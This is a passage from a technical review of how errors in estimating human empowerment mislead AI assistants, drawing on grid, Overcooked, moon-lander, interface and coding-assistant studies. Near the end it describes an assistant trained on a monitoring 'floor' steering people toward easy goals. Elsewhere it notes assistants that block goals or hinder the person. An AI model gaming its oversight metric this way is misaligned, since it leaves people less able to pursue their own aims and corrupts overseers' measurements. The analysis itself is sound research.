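The last two assistants both try to raise the person's empowerment, one using the count and the other the variance. The person nearly always succeeded with either, but took 68% more steps in the corner and 40% more in the centre with the variance assistant. Part of the delay comes from the assistant not knowing the goal. With the counting assistant, the person took 1.14 more steps in the corner and 2.89 more in the centre than with an assistant that knew the goal. Replacing the count with the variance added another 3.55 and 1.91 steps.

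Du and colleagues attribute the one failed trial to the inaccurate empowerment measure, which can occasionally lead the assistant to block the goal. This is the most direct published case of an estimation error misdirecting an assistant. But one failure in 100 could be chance, and the step counts have no error margins. The delays are better evidence than the failure because they are large and appear in both scenarios.

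The variance could lead an assistant to block a goal. Suppose one arrangement of the blocks leaves the person a three-by-three square of free cells, and another leaves a straight corridor of five. The person's empowerment is 3.17 bits in the square and 2.32 in the corridor. If every free cell is an equally likely end point, the variance of the person's position is 1.33 in the square and 2 in the corridor. An assistant that uses the variance therefore builds the corridor, even if the goal is in a corner of the square.

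The counting assistant is also an imperfect baseline. It counts the final positions of both the person and the blocks, although the person can't move blocks. If the sampled trajectories include the assistant's moves, its estimate of the person's empowerment includes variety that the assistant produced.

### More blocks, and a shared kitchen

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues compared ESR with Du's method, AvE, on the same task with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. They describe AvE as measuring the variance of end states in random trial runs. With two blocks, both methods earned similar final rewards, but AvE learned faster. With more blocks, ESR earned significantly more, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Two methods that infer the person's goal or reward also failed on all but the easiest version, so the trouble with crowded grids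 was not limited to methods that estimate empowerment.

The next experiment used Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare dishes together. A program trained to imitate human players took the person's role, and the assistant moved ingredients and dishes around the kitchen. The scores are average rewards in three kitchen layouts.

| Layout | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
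|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 ± 5.37 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 ± 0.69 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 ± 4.08 | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 69.26 |

Myers and colleagues say that AvE performs no better than a random assistant, but in the Cramped Room it did far worse, scoring 5.13 against the random assistant's 69.26. An assistant that had learned nothing useful should score about as well as a random one, so AvE must have been hindering the human.

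A wrong ranking of situations could explain that, and random trial runs could plausibly produce one. Each player has six possible actions per step, so a random run has about a 1 in 1.7 million chance of producing any particular sequence of eight actions, and cooking takes longer sequences. The score from these runs would mostly reflect how freely the cook can move around, and an assistant could raise it without helping with a dish.

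But AvE's target may also contribute to its deficit. AvE is designed to keep every state within reach, even those the cook has no use for, while ESR measures the influence of what the cook actually does. ESR also learns its scores from the interaction, while AvE computes them from simulated runs. Reward inference, which uses no empowerment estimate, also scored well below the random assistant in the Cramped Room, so some of AvE's deficit may come from the difficulty of training any assistant in such a narrow kitchen.

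ESR's scores were good enough for the assistant to help this simulated cook in all three layouts, but the results don't show that the scores were accurate. In the Coordination Ring, the trained assistant waited for the cook to put an onion into an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues interpret this as following the cook's lead, which increases the effect of the cook's action. An assistant whose only goal was to finish a dish quickly would presumably have filled the other pot. Nobody calculated the true values of effective empowerment, so we don't know whether the assistant ranked the two pots correctly by that measure.

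### Changing one part of ESR at a time

Three further experiments in the same paper kept most of ESR fixed. In the first, Myers and colleagues removed the assistant's action from the input to both critics. The assistant learned much worse, especially with many blocks. They suggest that knowing the assistant's action makes the estimate less noisy and the true future easier to pick out. That may be right, but removing the action also changes the quantity being estimated, from influence given the assistant's action to influence averaged over what the assistant might do. The example of the secretly swapped wires showed that these two quantities differ.

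The second experiment used the same empowerment estimate but a greedy assistant, which took whichever action scored best at that moment and ignored later rewards. It did far worse than the standard version, so a change in planning alone can cause a large difference in performance.

The third experiment changed only the calculation of the reward. ESR normally scores each action against one randomly drawn future state, which makes the reward noisy. If the vectors $\psi$ that represent future states follow a standard normal distribution, the average over all futures has a formula:

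$$\bar r = c\,e^{\|\phi\|^2/2}\,(\phi-\phi')^\top\phi,$$

where $\|\phi\|$ is the length of the vector $\phi$ and $c$ comes from the critic's constant offset. This removes the noise at the price of an assumption, so it exchanges variance for possible bias. Myers and colleagues found the simplified reward less effective. They blame the extra structure that the assumption demands of the learned vectors, but they give no figures.

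The formula itself suggests that the error depends on the state. Probabilities must add up to one, so under the same assumption $c\,e^{\|\phi\|^2/2}$ must equal one everywhere. If $c$ is constant, every $\phi$ must then have the same length, but training doesn't guarantee this. If $\phi$ has length 3 in one situation and length 4 in another, the factor is 33 times larger in the second. An assistant trained on this formula could pursue situations with long vectors instead of situations where the person has influence. The factor should equal one anyway, so leaving it out would avoid this particular distortion.

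### A copilot for a moon lander

Du and colleagues also tested the variance on the moon lander. The copilot shares the controls but can't see the landing site, so it has to work from the pilot's last 20 inputs. They first used simulated pilots with various handicaps, and they trained copilots with and without the empowerment term in the reward. The figures are percentages of successful landings.

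| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without empowerment | Copilot with empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Often repeats the last action | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways but never uses the main engine | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The empowerment term helped three of the four pilots and made little difference to the fourth. The comparison somewhat favours the term, because each figure is for the best copilot with that pilot, and Du and colleagues tuned the weight on empowerment, a setting the other copilots don't have.

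Twenty people then played 50 games with each kind of copilot. Du and colleagues varied the order of the copilots and didn't tell participants how they differed. Both copilots had trained with the simulated pilot that repeats its actions, and they kept learning as each person played. Average success rose from 17% without the empowerment term to 33% with it (p < 0.0001).

Participants also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier, with an average rating of 6.4 out of 7, compared with 5.55 for the other copilot. They rated their control over the lander at 4.7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the empowerment copilot slowed and steadied the lander but left them with less control over the side thrusters.

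The study isolates the effect of adding the variance to the reward, which was beneficial. It didn't test a copilot with a more accurate estimate, so we can't tell how much the inaccuracy hurt performance. A bonus for slow and level flight might have worked just as well.

#### Why a crude score can still help

The copilot estimated the variance from only ten random runs per state. If the end positions along one axis are normally distributed, the standard deviation of this estimate is 47% of the true variance. When one state's true variance is twice another's, the estimates put the two states in the wrong order about 16% of the time. The error rate falls to about 0.1% when the true variances differ by a factor of ten. A crude score is therefore good enough as long as the copilot mainly has to distinguish very different states.

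Du and colleagues have some evidence that the variance rises and falls with empowerment. They compared it with the known empowerment of a pendulum, and both were highest when the pendulum stood upright and low when it had too little energy to reach that position.

Even a large difference in variance between states can be misleading if it comes from noise that varies between them, a weakness of the variance that Du and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose gusts of wind affect the left half of the landing area. The pilot's control contributes a variance of 4 on both sides, and noise adds 9 on the left and 1 on the right. The pilot has less influence on the left (0.27 bits, against 1.16 on the right), but the total variance there is higher (13, against 5). More computation makes it more likely that the windy side is wrongly favoured. This would happen about 91% of the time with ten runs from each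 side, and almost always with a hundred.

#### When the copilot would not land

Putting too much weight on empowerment caused hovering. Du and colleagues describe this as a limitation of assistance through pure empowerment, since a copilot that puts stability first can prevent landing.

An exact calculation would probably also favour staying in the air, because a lander in the air can still reach many positions, whereas the game ends soon after it touches down. A copilot with a perfect estimate and the same heavy weight on empowerment might therefore hover too, so it would be wrong to blame the variance alone.

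### Interfaces trained on a variational bound

The variance is not a bound on anything, so the lander study can't test variational estimates. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, did use a variational lower bound as the training signal with real people. They wanted an interface that translates a person's commands into actions without knowing what the person wants. Their method, MIMI, maximises the mutual information between a command $X$ and the change from the present state $S$ to the next state $S'$:

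$$I(X;S,S') = I(X;S) + I(X;S' \mid S).$$

The first term measures how consistently the person's commands depend on the situation. Reddy and colleagues include it because they expect a confusing interface to make people's commands erratic. The second term is effective empowerment over one step, averaged over situations.

They estimated the total with TUBA, a version of the NWJ bound with an additional learned term. Each interface had only ten episodes of data, and they stopped training the estimator after 1,000 steps so that nobody had to wait. They argue this is acceptable because they use the estimates only to compare interfaces. Their argument holds if stopping early lowers every interface's estimate by about the same amount.

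In the MIMI study, 12 people used a mouse to move a cursor to a target through an interface that rotated their movements by some angle. MIMI tried at most 30 angles per person, searching for the one with the highest estimate. People did much better with the interfaces it found than with random ones. Across people and interfaces, the rank correlation between the estimate and performance was 0.87.

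This is encouraging for variational estimates, but the task was an easy test of the estimator. The interfaces differed in a single number, so the estimator had to learn nearly the same relationship each time and its errors were probably similar. The correlation also can't show which of the two terms in the objective produced the result.

MIMI usually settled on one of two angles, one that left the mouse's movement unchanged and one that reversed it. Like the swapped connections in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example, a reversed mouse transmits as much information as a normal one, so even an exact calculation could give it a high score. The participants evidently learned to compensate for the reversal.

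Reddy and colleagues also computed their score for existing recordings of people who typed with their eyes, controlled a simulated robot arm or played the lander game. The score's rank correlation with success averaged 0.43, but it was strongly negative in one set of lander recordings. In those games, the assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many of the pilot's commands, which reduced the pilot's influence over the next moment but increased it over the rest of the game. The correlation became positive when Reddy and colleagues measured influence on the final state instead.

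A perfect estimator would have made the same mistake over one step, so the mistake came from the short horizon rather than the bound's bias. The researchers could tell that the longer horizon was better only because they already knew how well the pilots had done. An assistant that doesn't know the person's goal can't check its horizon this way.

### A coding assistant that stops at open choices

Ellis and colleagues tested Empower, their method for training coding assistants, on 554 programming problems. A larger language model played the programmer, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and then writing up to ten tokens of its own. Ellis and colleagues compared assistants trained with Empower to untrained assistants and to assistants trained on completions of fixed or random length. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with standard errors of one to two percentage points.

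| Simulated programmer | Assistant | With Empower | With the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0 | 10.1 |

Empower did best in every pairing, though its lead in the second row is within the error. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 192% over an assistant trained on fixed-length completions. The improvement over an assistant trained on 20-token completions averages 107% across all six pairings, and only the first pairing, at 191%, comes close to the abstract's figure.

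The comparison with fixed lengths is well controlled because the assistants learned from the same programs, and only the point where each training example stopped was different. The results therefore show that stopping where the next text becomes hard to predict works better than stopping after a set number of tokens.

These results don't show that the person's empowerment is the reason. Text to which a language model assigns high probability is also more likely to be correct, so an assistant that stops when that probability drops would make fewer mistakes even if it weren't designed around empowerment. Telling the two explanations apart would require cases where they predict different results, such as the choice of a variable name.

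#### Eighteen programmers

In the study with people, 18 participants each worked on one of two problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant came first.

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
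|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference for Empower was statistically significant (p = 0.015, one-sided test), as were the differences in acceptance and deletion, but the difference in relevance was not.

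Shorter and rarer suggestions may explain much of this. Judging by the acceptance rates, people accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted about 22% of the text they had accepted from Empower and 16% of the text from the other. Empower took up less of their attention, which is a benefit, but an untrained assistant that made fewer suggestions might have done as well. The simulated experiments included an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens. With Llama as the programmer, Llama accepted that assistant's suggestions more often than Empower's but produced fewer correct programs with them.

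Users' preference for an assistant is also weak evidence that it has empowered them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. The participants in Ellis and colleagues' study may well have kept more control over their programs with Empower, but that study didn't measure control.

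### What a fair test of the estimator would need

To measure the effect of estimation error, an experiment has to change the estimate while keeping the target and the training the same. The block-moving experiment with two scores comes closest. ESR's simplified reward comes next, but there are no figures for it. The comparison between ESR and AvE changes the estimate, the target and the training at once. Yang and colleagues' experiment with a bystander compared two objectives but used only one way of estimating empowerment. Garg and colleagues compared several estimators on the same recordings, but tested only their own when they used empowerment to reward an exploring agent.

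ESR and AvE could have behaved differently even without estimation errors, because they have different targets and the choice of target can change which state ranks best.

Success at a task is also an imperfect measure of an estimator's accuracy. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' random environments, exact empowerment had an average rank correlation of only 0.58 with a score based on how likely the person is to achieve each possible goal. A biased estimate could therefore lead to more success than an accurate one if its errors happened to favour states that are useful to the person. The theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that links effective empowerment to reward doesn't rule this out, because it only gives a lower bound on the person's average reward, and the reward can fall while that bound rises. The theorem also assumes, among other things, that goals are spread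 evenly over all states.

An experiment would therefore have to record the person's true empowerment as well as their success. This is possible in Du and colleagues' block world, which is deterministic and small enough for a program to list every position the person could reach. One could train the same assistant separately on the exact number, a sampled count, the variance and a learned bound, then compare the person's true empowerment under each version.

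## Ways to detect and reduce wrong rankings

Most assistants work in worlds larger than Du's grid of blocks, so designers usually have only estimates of empowerment. They can still bound the error, replace the part of the method that causes it, or have the assistant hold back when two estimates are too close.

### Enclosing the value between two bounds

A learned dynamics model often supplies the probability $p(y \mid x, s)$ of an outcome as well as a sample of it. Designers then don't need to train a critic. They draw $K$ actions from the source distribution, run the model once for each, and compare each outcome's probability under its own action with its average probability under the other actions drawn. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* gives a lower and an upper bound of this kind:

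$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y_1\mid x_1)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}p(y_1\mid x_j)}\right]\leq I(X;Y)\leq\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y_1\mid x_1)}{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=2}^{K}p(y_1\mid x_j)}\right].$$

The left side is InfoNCE with a perfect critic. The right side leaves the true action out of the average and is too high for the same reason MINE's estimates are.

Suppose a model gives a person eight actions in a large room and four in a small one. Each action produces its own outcome 90% of the time and otherwise one of the others at random. If the person is equally likely to pick each action, the mutual information is 2.25 bits in the large room and 1.37 bits in the small one. With 64 draws, the lower and upper bounds are 2.19 and 2.32 bits for the large room, and 1.35 and 1.40 bits for the small one. The large room's lower bound is above the small room's upper bound, so estimator bias can't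 reverse the order. With only eight draws, the large room's bounds are 1.72 and 3.15 bits, and the lower one is only just above the small room's upper bound.

The method requires $K^2$ probability evaluations per batch and no training. If each action always produces the same outcome, some batches contain no other action that could have produced the outcome, and the upper bound is infinite. Even with noise, the upper bound had large bias and variance in the paper's tests on Gaussian data when batches were small. Designers can avoid this by replacing the average with any fixed distribution $q(y)$ that covers every outcome, though a poor choice of $q$ makes the bound loose. The bounds are also easier to compute if $Y$ is a whole path of states, because a one-step model directly gives the probability of a path but not of a state five steps later.

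When the list of possible inputs is short, designers can average over all of them instead of over a sample. Garg and colleagues do this with their 50 skills, so their estimator has no sampling gap. Its errors come from the learned distributions, the search for good skills and ordinary sampling noise.

A bracket for one source distribution says nothing about the source gap. For empowerment, the upper bound has to hold for every source, and a classical result provides one. For any distribution $q$ over outcomes,

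$$\mathcal{E}(s)\leq\max_x D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x,s)\,\|\,q(y)\big),$$

with equality for the best $q$. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, interpret empowerment as the radius of the region of futures that an agent can reach, with the best $q$ at its centre. In both rooms of the example, every action is equally far from the even distribution, so the bound equals the mutual information and the ranking holds for empowerment too. The maximum must cover every action, though. If a search through millions of action sequences misses the most distinctive one, the result may no longer be an upper bound.

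If the model is wrong about a room, all these bounds enclose the wrong number.

### Exact capacity on a small version of the problem

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes empowerment itself when a designer can list the actions, the outcomes and their probabilities. Pinto and Ribeiro (2026), in *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel*, set out its steps, which in the notation used here are:

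1. Start with equal probabilities for all actions and compute the resulting distribution of outcomes, $p(y)$.
2. For each action, compute the divergence $D(x)$ between its outcomes and $p(y)$, in bits.
3. Multiply each action's probability by $2^{D(x)}$, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
4. Repeat until no action's probability grows by more than a factor of $2^a$ in a round. The value is then within $a$ bits of the capacity.

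Suppose a person can press a switch that works half the time, or leave it alone. The true empowerment is 0.32 bits. After one round, the algorithm bounds it between 0.315 and 0.415 bits, and after six rounds the bounds are less than 0.01 bits apart.

The stopping rule guarantees the value but not the source distribution. *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity-Achieving Input Distributions* (2022) proves that no general stopping rule can exist for the best source distribution. This doesn't affect rankings, because they depend only on the values.

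The amount of computation grows quickly with the size of the problem. For $m$ actions, $n$ outcomes and an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm* (2024) puts it on the order of $mn\log(m)/\varepsilon$ operations. With five moves per step, five steps and 1,000 final states, an accuracy of 0.01 takes a few billion operations. Ten steps take about 6,000 times as many. Pinto and Ribeiro used graphics processors to handle inputs of up to 31 bits, or about two billion possible inputs, for a channel that randomly deletes bits. This was possible because that channel's probabilities can be computed from small stored tables, which is not true of a household's.

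Designers can therefore use the algorithm to test an estimator rather than replace it. They build a small version of the assistant's world, compute the exact values, and run the learned estimator on the same states. They can then measure how often the estimator picks the true best state and how many bits of empowerment the person loses when it doesn't. These measures are more useful than a correlation, which can hide both. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues computed capacities for 50,000 states to within $10^{-8}$ nats and checked 150 of them with a separate solver, so numerical error is unlikely to explain the disagreements they found between exact scores.

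Simplifying the world can change the ranking. Removing actions or merging final outcomes can only lower the capacity, but may lower it more in one room than in another. An estimator that passes the test may still fail on longer action sequences, where the true values are higher.

### A formula in place of the critic

For continuous movements, designers can approximate the channel with one whose capacity has a formula. Shah and colleagues start from the path the system would follow if nobody acted. They compute how much each small action would change the final state, add normally distributed noise, and limit the total strength of the actions. The problem then splits into independent directions, and an algorithm called water-filling divides the strength among them. The direction with the clearest effect gets the most, and weaker ones get some only if the limit is high enough.

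For example, suppose a unit of strength produces a signal four times the noise in one direction and equal to the noise in another. With one unit in total, water-filling puts 0.875 in the first direction and 0.125 in the second. The capacity is

$$\tfrac12\log_2(1+4\times0.875)+\tfrac12\log_2(1+0.125)\approx1.17\text{ bits}.$$

With half a unit, all of it goes to the first direction and the capacity is 0.79 bits.

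The calculation is exact for the simplified channel, so a badly trained critic or a poor choice of source can't distort the ranking, but the linear approximation still can. A latch that opens only under a firm push doesn't respond to a tiny one, so the estimate counts the person as having no control over the door. An object a few centimetres from a wall responds to a tiny push just like an object in open space, so both get the same estimate. The errors are likely to be largest near contacts and obstacles, which are common in homes.

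Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, note that linearising around inaction is reasonable when actions are small. They instead linearise around a candidate sequence of actions and search for the sequence with the highest capacity. Their method needs only first derivatives of the dynamics, whereas earlier controllers needed second derivatives, but it takes many simulated runs. The results also depend heavily on the planning horizon, and a longer horizon doesn't always help.

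In tests, an agent had to swing up a pendulum and received a reward only when the pendulum was upright. The agent failed with the reward alone. One version of the controller kept a pendulum on a cart upright 76% of the time using empowerment alone and 99% of the time using both empowerment and the reward. It kept a double pendulum upright 3% of the time using empowerment alone and 46% of the time using both.

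In the experiment closest to assistance, Shah and colleagues joined two pendulums with an elastic tendon. When one agent acted to raise the other's estimated empowerment, the other's pendulum reached the upright position at torques too weak to lift it there alone. The estimates were therefore accurate enough to distinguish a hanging pendulum from an upright one. Neither study compared its estimates with exact capacities, so the size of the linearisation error is unknown.

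### Adjusting the contrastive bounds

Designers without a usable dynamics model can change the estimator's settings. Adding candidates raises InfoNCE's ceiling, but each additional bit requires twice as many candidates and four times as many scores. SMILE caps large weights, which reduces variance but adds bias. If the weights average one, capping them at $e^\tau$ keeps the variance of an average over $n$ pairings below $e^\tau/n$, however high the mutual information is.

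The mixed bound replaces InfoNCE's average over candidates, $m$, with $\alpha m+(1-\alpha)q(y)$, where $q$ is a separate model of how common each outcome is. It reduces to InfoNCE at $\alpha=1$ and to the NWJ bound at $\alpha=0$. For values in between, its ceiling is about $\log(K/\alpha)$, though the exact ceiling can be up to one nat higher.

The table shows results for all three methods in situations like those used earlier. Each method has a perfect critic and exact averages, and any that needs candidate actions gets 64. SMILE caps weights at $e^5$, and the mixed bound uses $\alpha=0.01$. The panel has 22 on/off switches and works half the time.

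| | True value | InfoNCE | SMILE | Mixed bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable panel | 11 bits | 3.0 | 12.0 | 7.0 |
| 1,024 reliable outcomes | 10 bits | 5.9 | 12.7 | 10.0 |
| Reliable 16-way switch | 4 bits | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

SMILE and the mixed bound correctly rank the panel above the 16-way switch, unlike InfoNCE. But all three methods wrongly rank the 1,024 reliable outcomes above the panel. The mixed bound underestimates the panel, while SMILE overestimates the reliable outcomes by more than it overestimates the panel.

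The gradient tests in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* showed that the best $\alpha$ depends on the true mutual information, which is unknown, so no single setting suits every situation. Designers could repeat a comparison with several caps and values of $\alpha$. If the ranking changes, it depends on the estimator.

### Repeating the comparison

Using the same random draws for both situations reduces the noise in a comparison. An assistant considering whether to move a table can run its model with the table in each position, using the same action sequences and simulated disturbances, and average the differences. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3 bits and the two have a correlation of 0.8, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.19 bits, compared with 0.42 for independent draws. Independent draws would need five times as many runs for the same precision. The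 method takes almost no extra work, but it helps only if the situations are similar enough for the same draws to have similar effects, and it does not change the bias.

Training is also random, so designers should repeat the comparison with several critics and several dynamics models. EELMA's rankings of o3 and GPT-4o-mini changed with the random seed, which a single run would not have shown. Each repetition requires a full training run.

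Disagreement among the repetitions is a clear warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that the ranking is right. Models trained on the same data all miss whatever the data leave out. If nobody recorded whether the lamp was on, every model will undervalue the light switch. If every model assumes a single noise level for two rooms, they will all reverse the ranking in the same way. Suppose the models share an error with a standard deviation of 0.4 bits and each adds an independent error of 0.1. Ten models then differ by only about 0.1 bits, and their average appears accurate to 0.03 bits but is typically wrong by about 0.4.

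Estimators that use critics can agree and still be wrong. InfoNCE, MINE and SMILE all failed Song and Ermon's test with two independent images, so a majority vote among the three would have given the wrong answer.

Listing the sources of error doesn't show how large each one is. Jian and colleagues describe their own decomposition as an accounting of approximations and say it doesn't establish that any of the terms is small. To expose a shared error, designers have to vary the assumption they suspect, for example by adding a variable to the state, fitting a separate noise level to each room or collecting data from actions that people rarely take.

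### When the difference is too small to act on

An assistant can leave things as they are or ask the person, instead of acting on a ranking, when the estimated advantage doesn't exceed the combined uncertainty.

Suppose the person in the table example has five possible moves. The bounds put their empowerment at 1.70 to 1.80 bits if the table stays and 2.05 to 2.15 bits if the assistant moves it. The midpoints differ by 0.35 bits, which looks like a good reason to move it.

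1. In the worst case within the brackets, the advantage is $2.05-1.80=0.25$ bits.
2. The ends of the brackets come from random draws. Allowing 0.06 bits for this noise leaves 0.19.
3. Tests suggest that the model's predicted probabilities are within 1% of the truth in total variation. By the inequality for model error, each value could then be off by 0.10 bits, or 0.20 for the two together. That leaves −0.01.

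The assistant should leave the table alone or ask. If better data reduced the model error to 0.5%, the allowance would fall to 0.11 bits. That would leave an advantage of 0.08 bits, and the assistant could move the table.

The rule is cautious, because the errors would cancel the advantage only if they all pointed the same way. An assistant with symmetric errors would do better on average by acting on any positive difference. But moving things can be hard to undo, and an assistant that searches through many actions tends to pick the ones it overestimates. Asking the person takes some of their attention, but the answer can also reveal whether they want the additional options, which can't be learned from any estimate of empowerment.

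The rule's weak point is the error figure in its third step, which designers rarely know. None of the assistance experiments described earlier tested such a rule, so it is unknown how often it would prevent harm or leave an assistant idle.

### Checking against what people achieve

The remaining check uses no critic or dynamics model. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a "satisfaction floor" from records of what people tried to do and what happened. It takes four steps:

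1. Divide the records into periods, and note which of $N$ possible goals the person pursued in each.
2. Calculate the share of periods in which the person attained that goal, $\bar P$.
3. Calculate how many of the $N$ goals an average period satisfied, intended or not, $\bar K$. The chance that a period satisfies a randomly chosen goal is then $\bar K/N$.
4. Compare the two rates:

$$\text{floor}=\bar P\log_2\frac{\bar P}{\bar K/N}+(1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-\bar K/N}.$$

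If all goals are equally common, the floor is at most the mutual information between the person's goal and the path of events. This mutual information is at most the person's empowerment over the period, when $Y$ is the whole path and the person can react along the way. The proof reduces each record to whether the person attained the goal, and discarding the other details cannot increase the information.

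Suppose people have eight goals, attain the one they pursue 75% of the time, and satisfy 1.2 goals per period on average. The chance rate is then 1.2/8, or 15%, and the floor on their empowerment is 1.30 bits. If an assistant estimates their empowerment over the same period at 0.9 bits, the estimate is too low. With 200 periods, the success rate is uncertain by about six percentage points, but even at 69% the floor is 1.07 bits, still above the estimate. If success later drops to 50% after the assistant rearranges the room, the floor falls to 0.49 bits. That drop is a sign that something has gone wrong, even if estimated empowerment has risen.

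A success rate of zero still gives a floor of 0.23 bits in this example, because consistent failure also provides information about the goal. Designers therefore need to check that success is above chance before they treat a high floor as a good result.

The floor can be far below the true value. In the simulated environments, every outcome satisfied exactly one goal, and in that case the formula equals another floor that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculated. That floor averaged 0.274 bits, less than half the average empowerment of 0.585 bits. So a higher floor in one room doesn't prove that the person has more empowerment there. The floor also depends on the list of goals, on how designers divide the records, and on knowing what each person was trying to do, which may mean asking them. The only evidence so far is the proof and these simulations, which used no records from real users.

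Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using the floor to monitor an assistant, but warn that rewarding a system on a measurement corrupts that measurement. An assistant trained to raise the floor could steer people towards goals that are easy to attain. The success rate would rise, but the records would no longer show whether people could still do what they had originally wanted.
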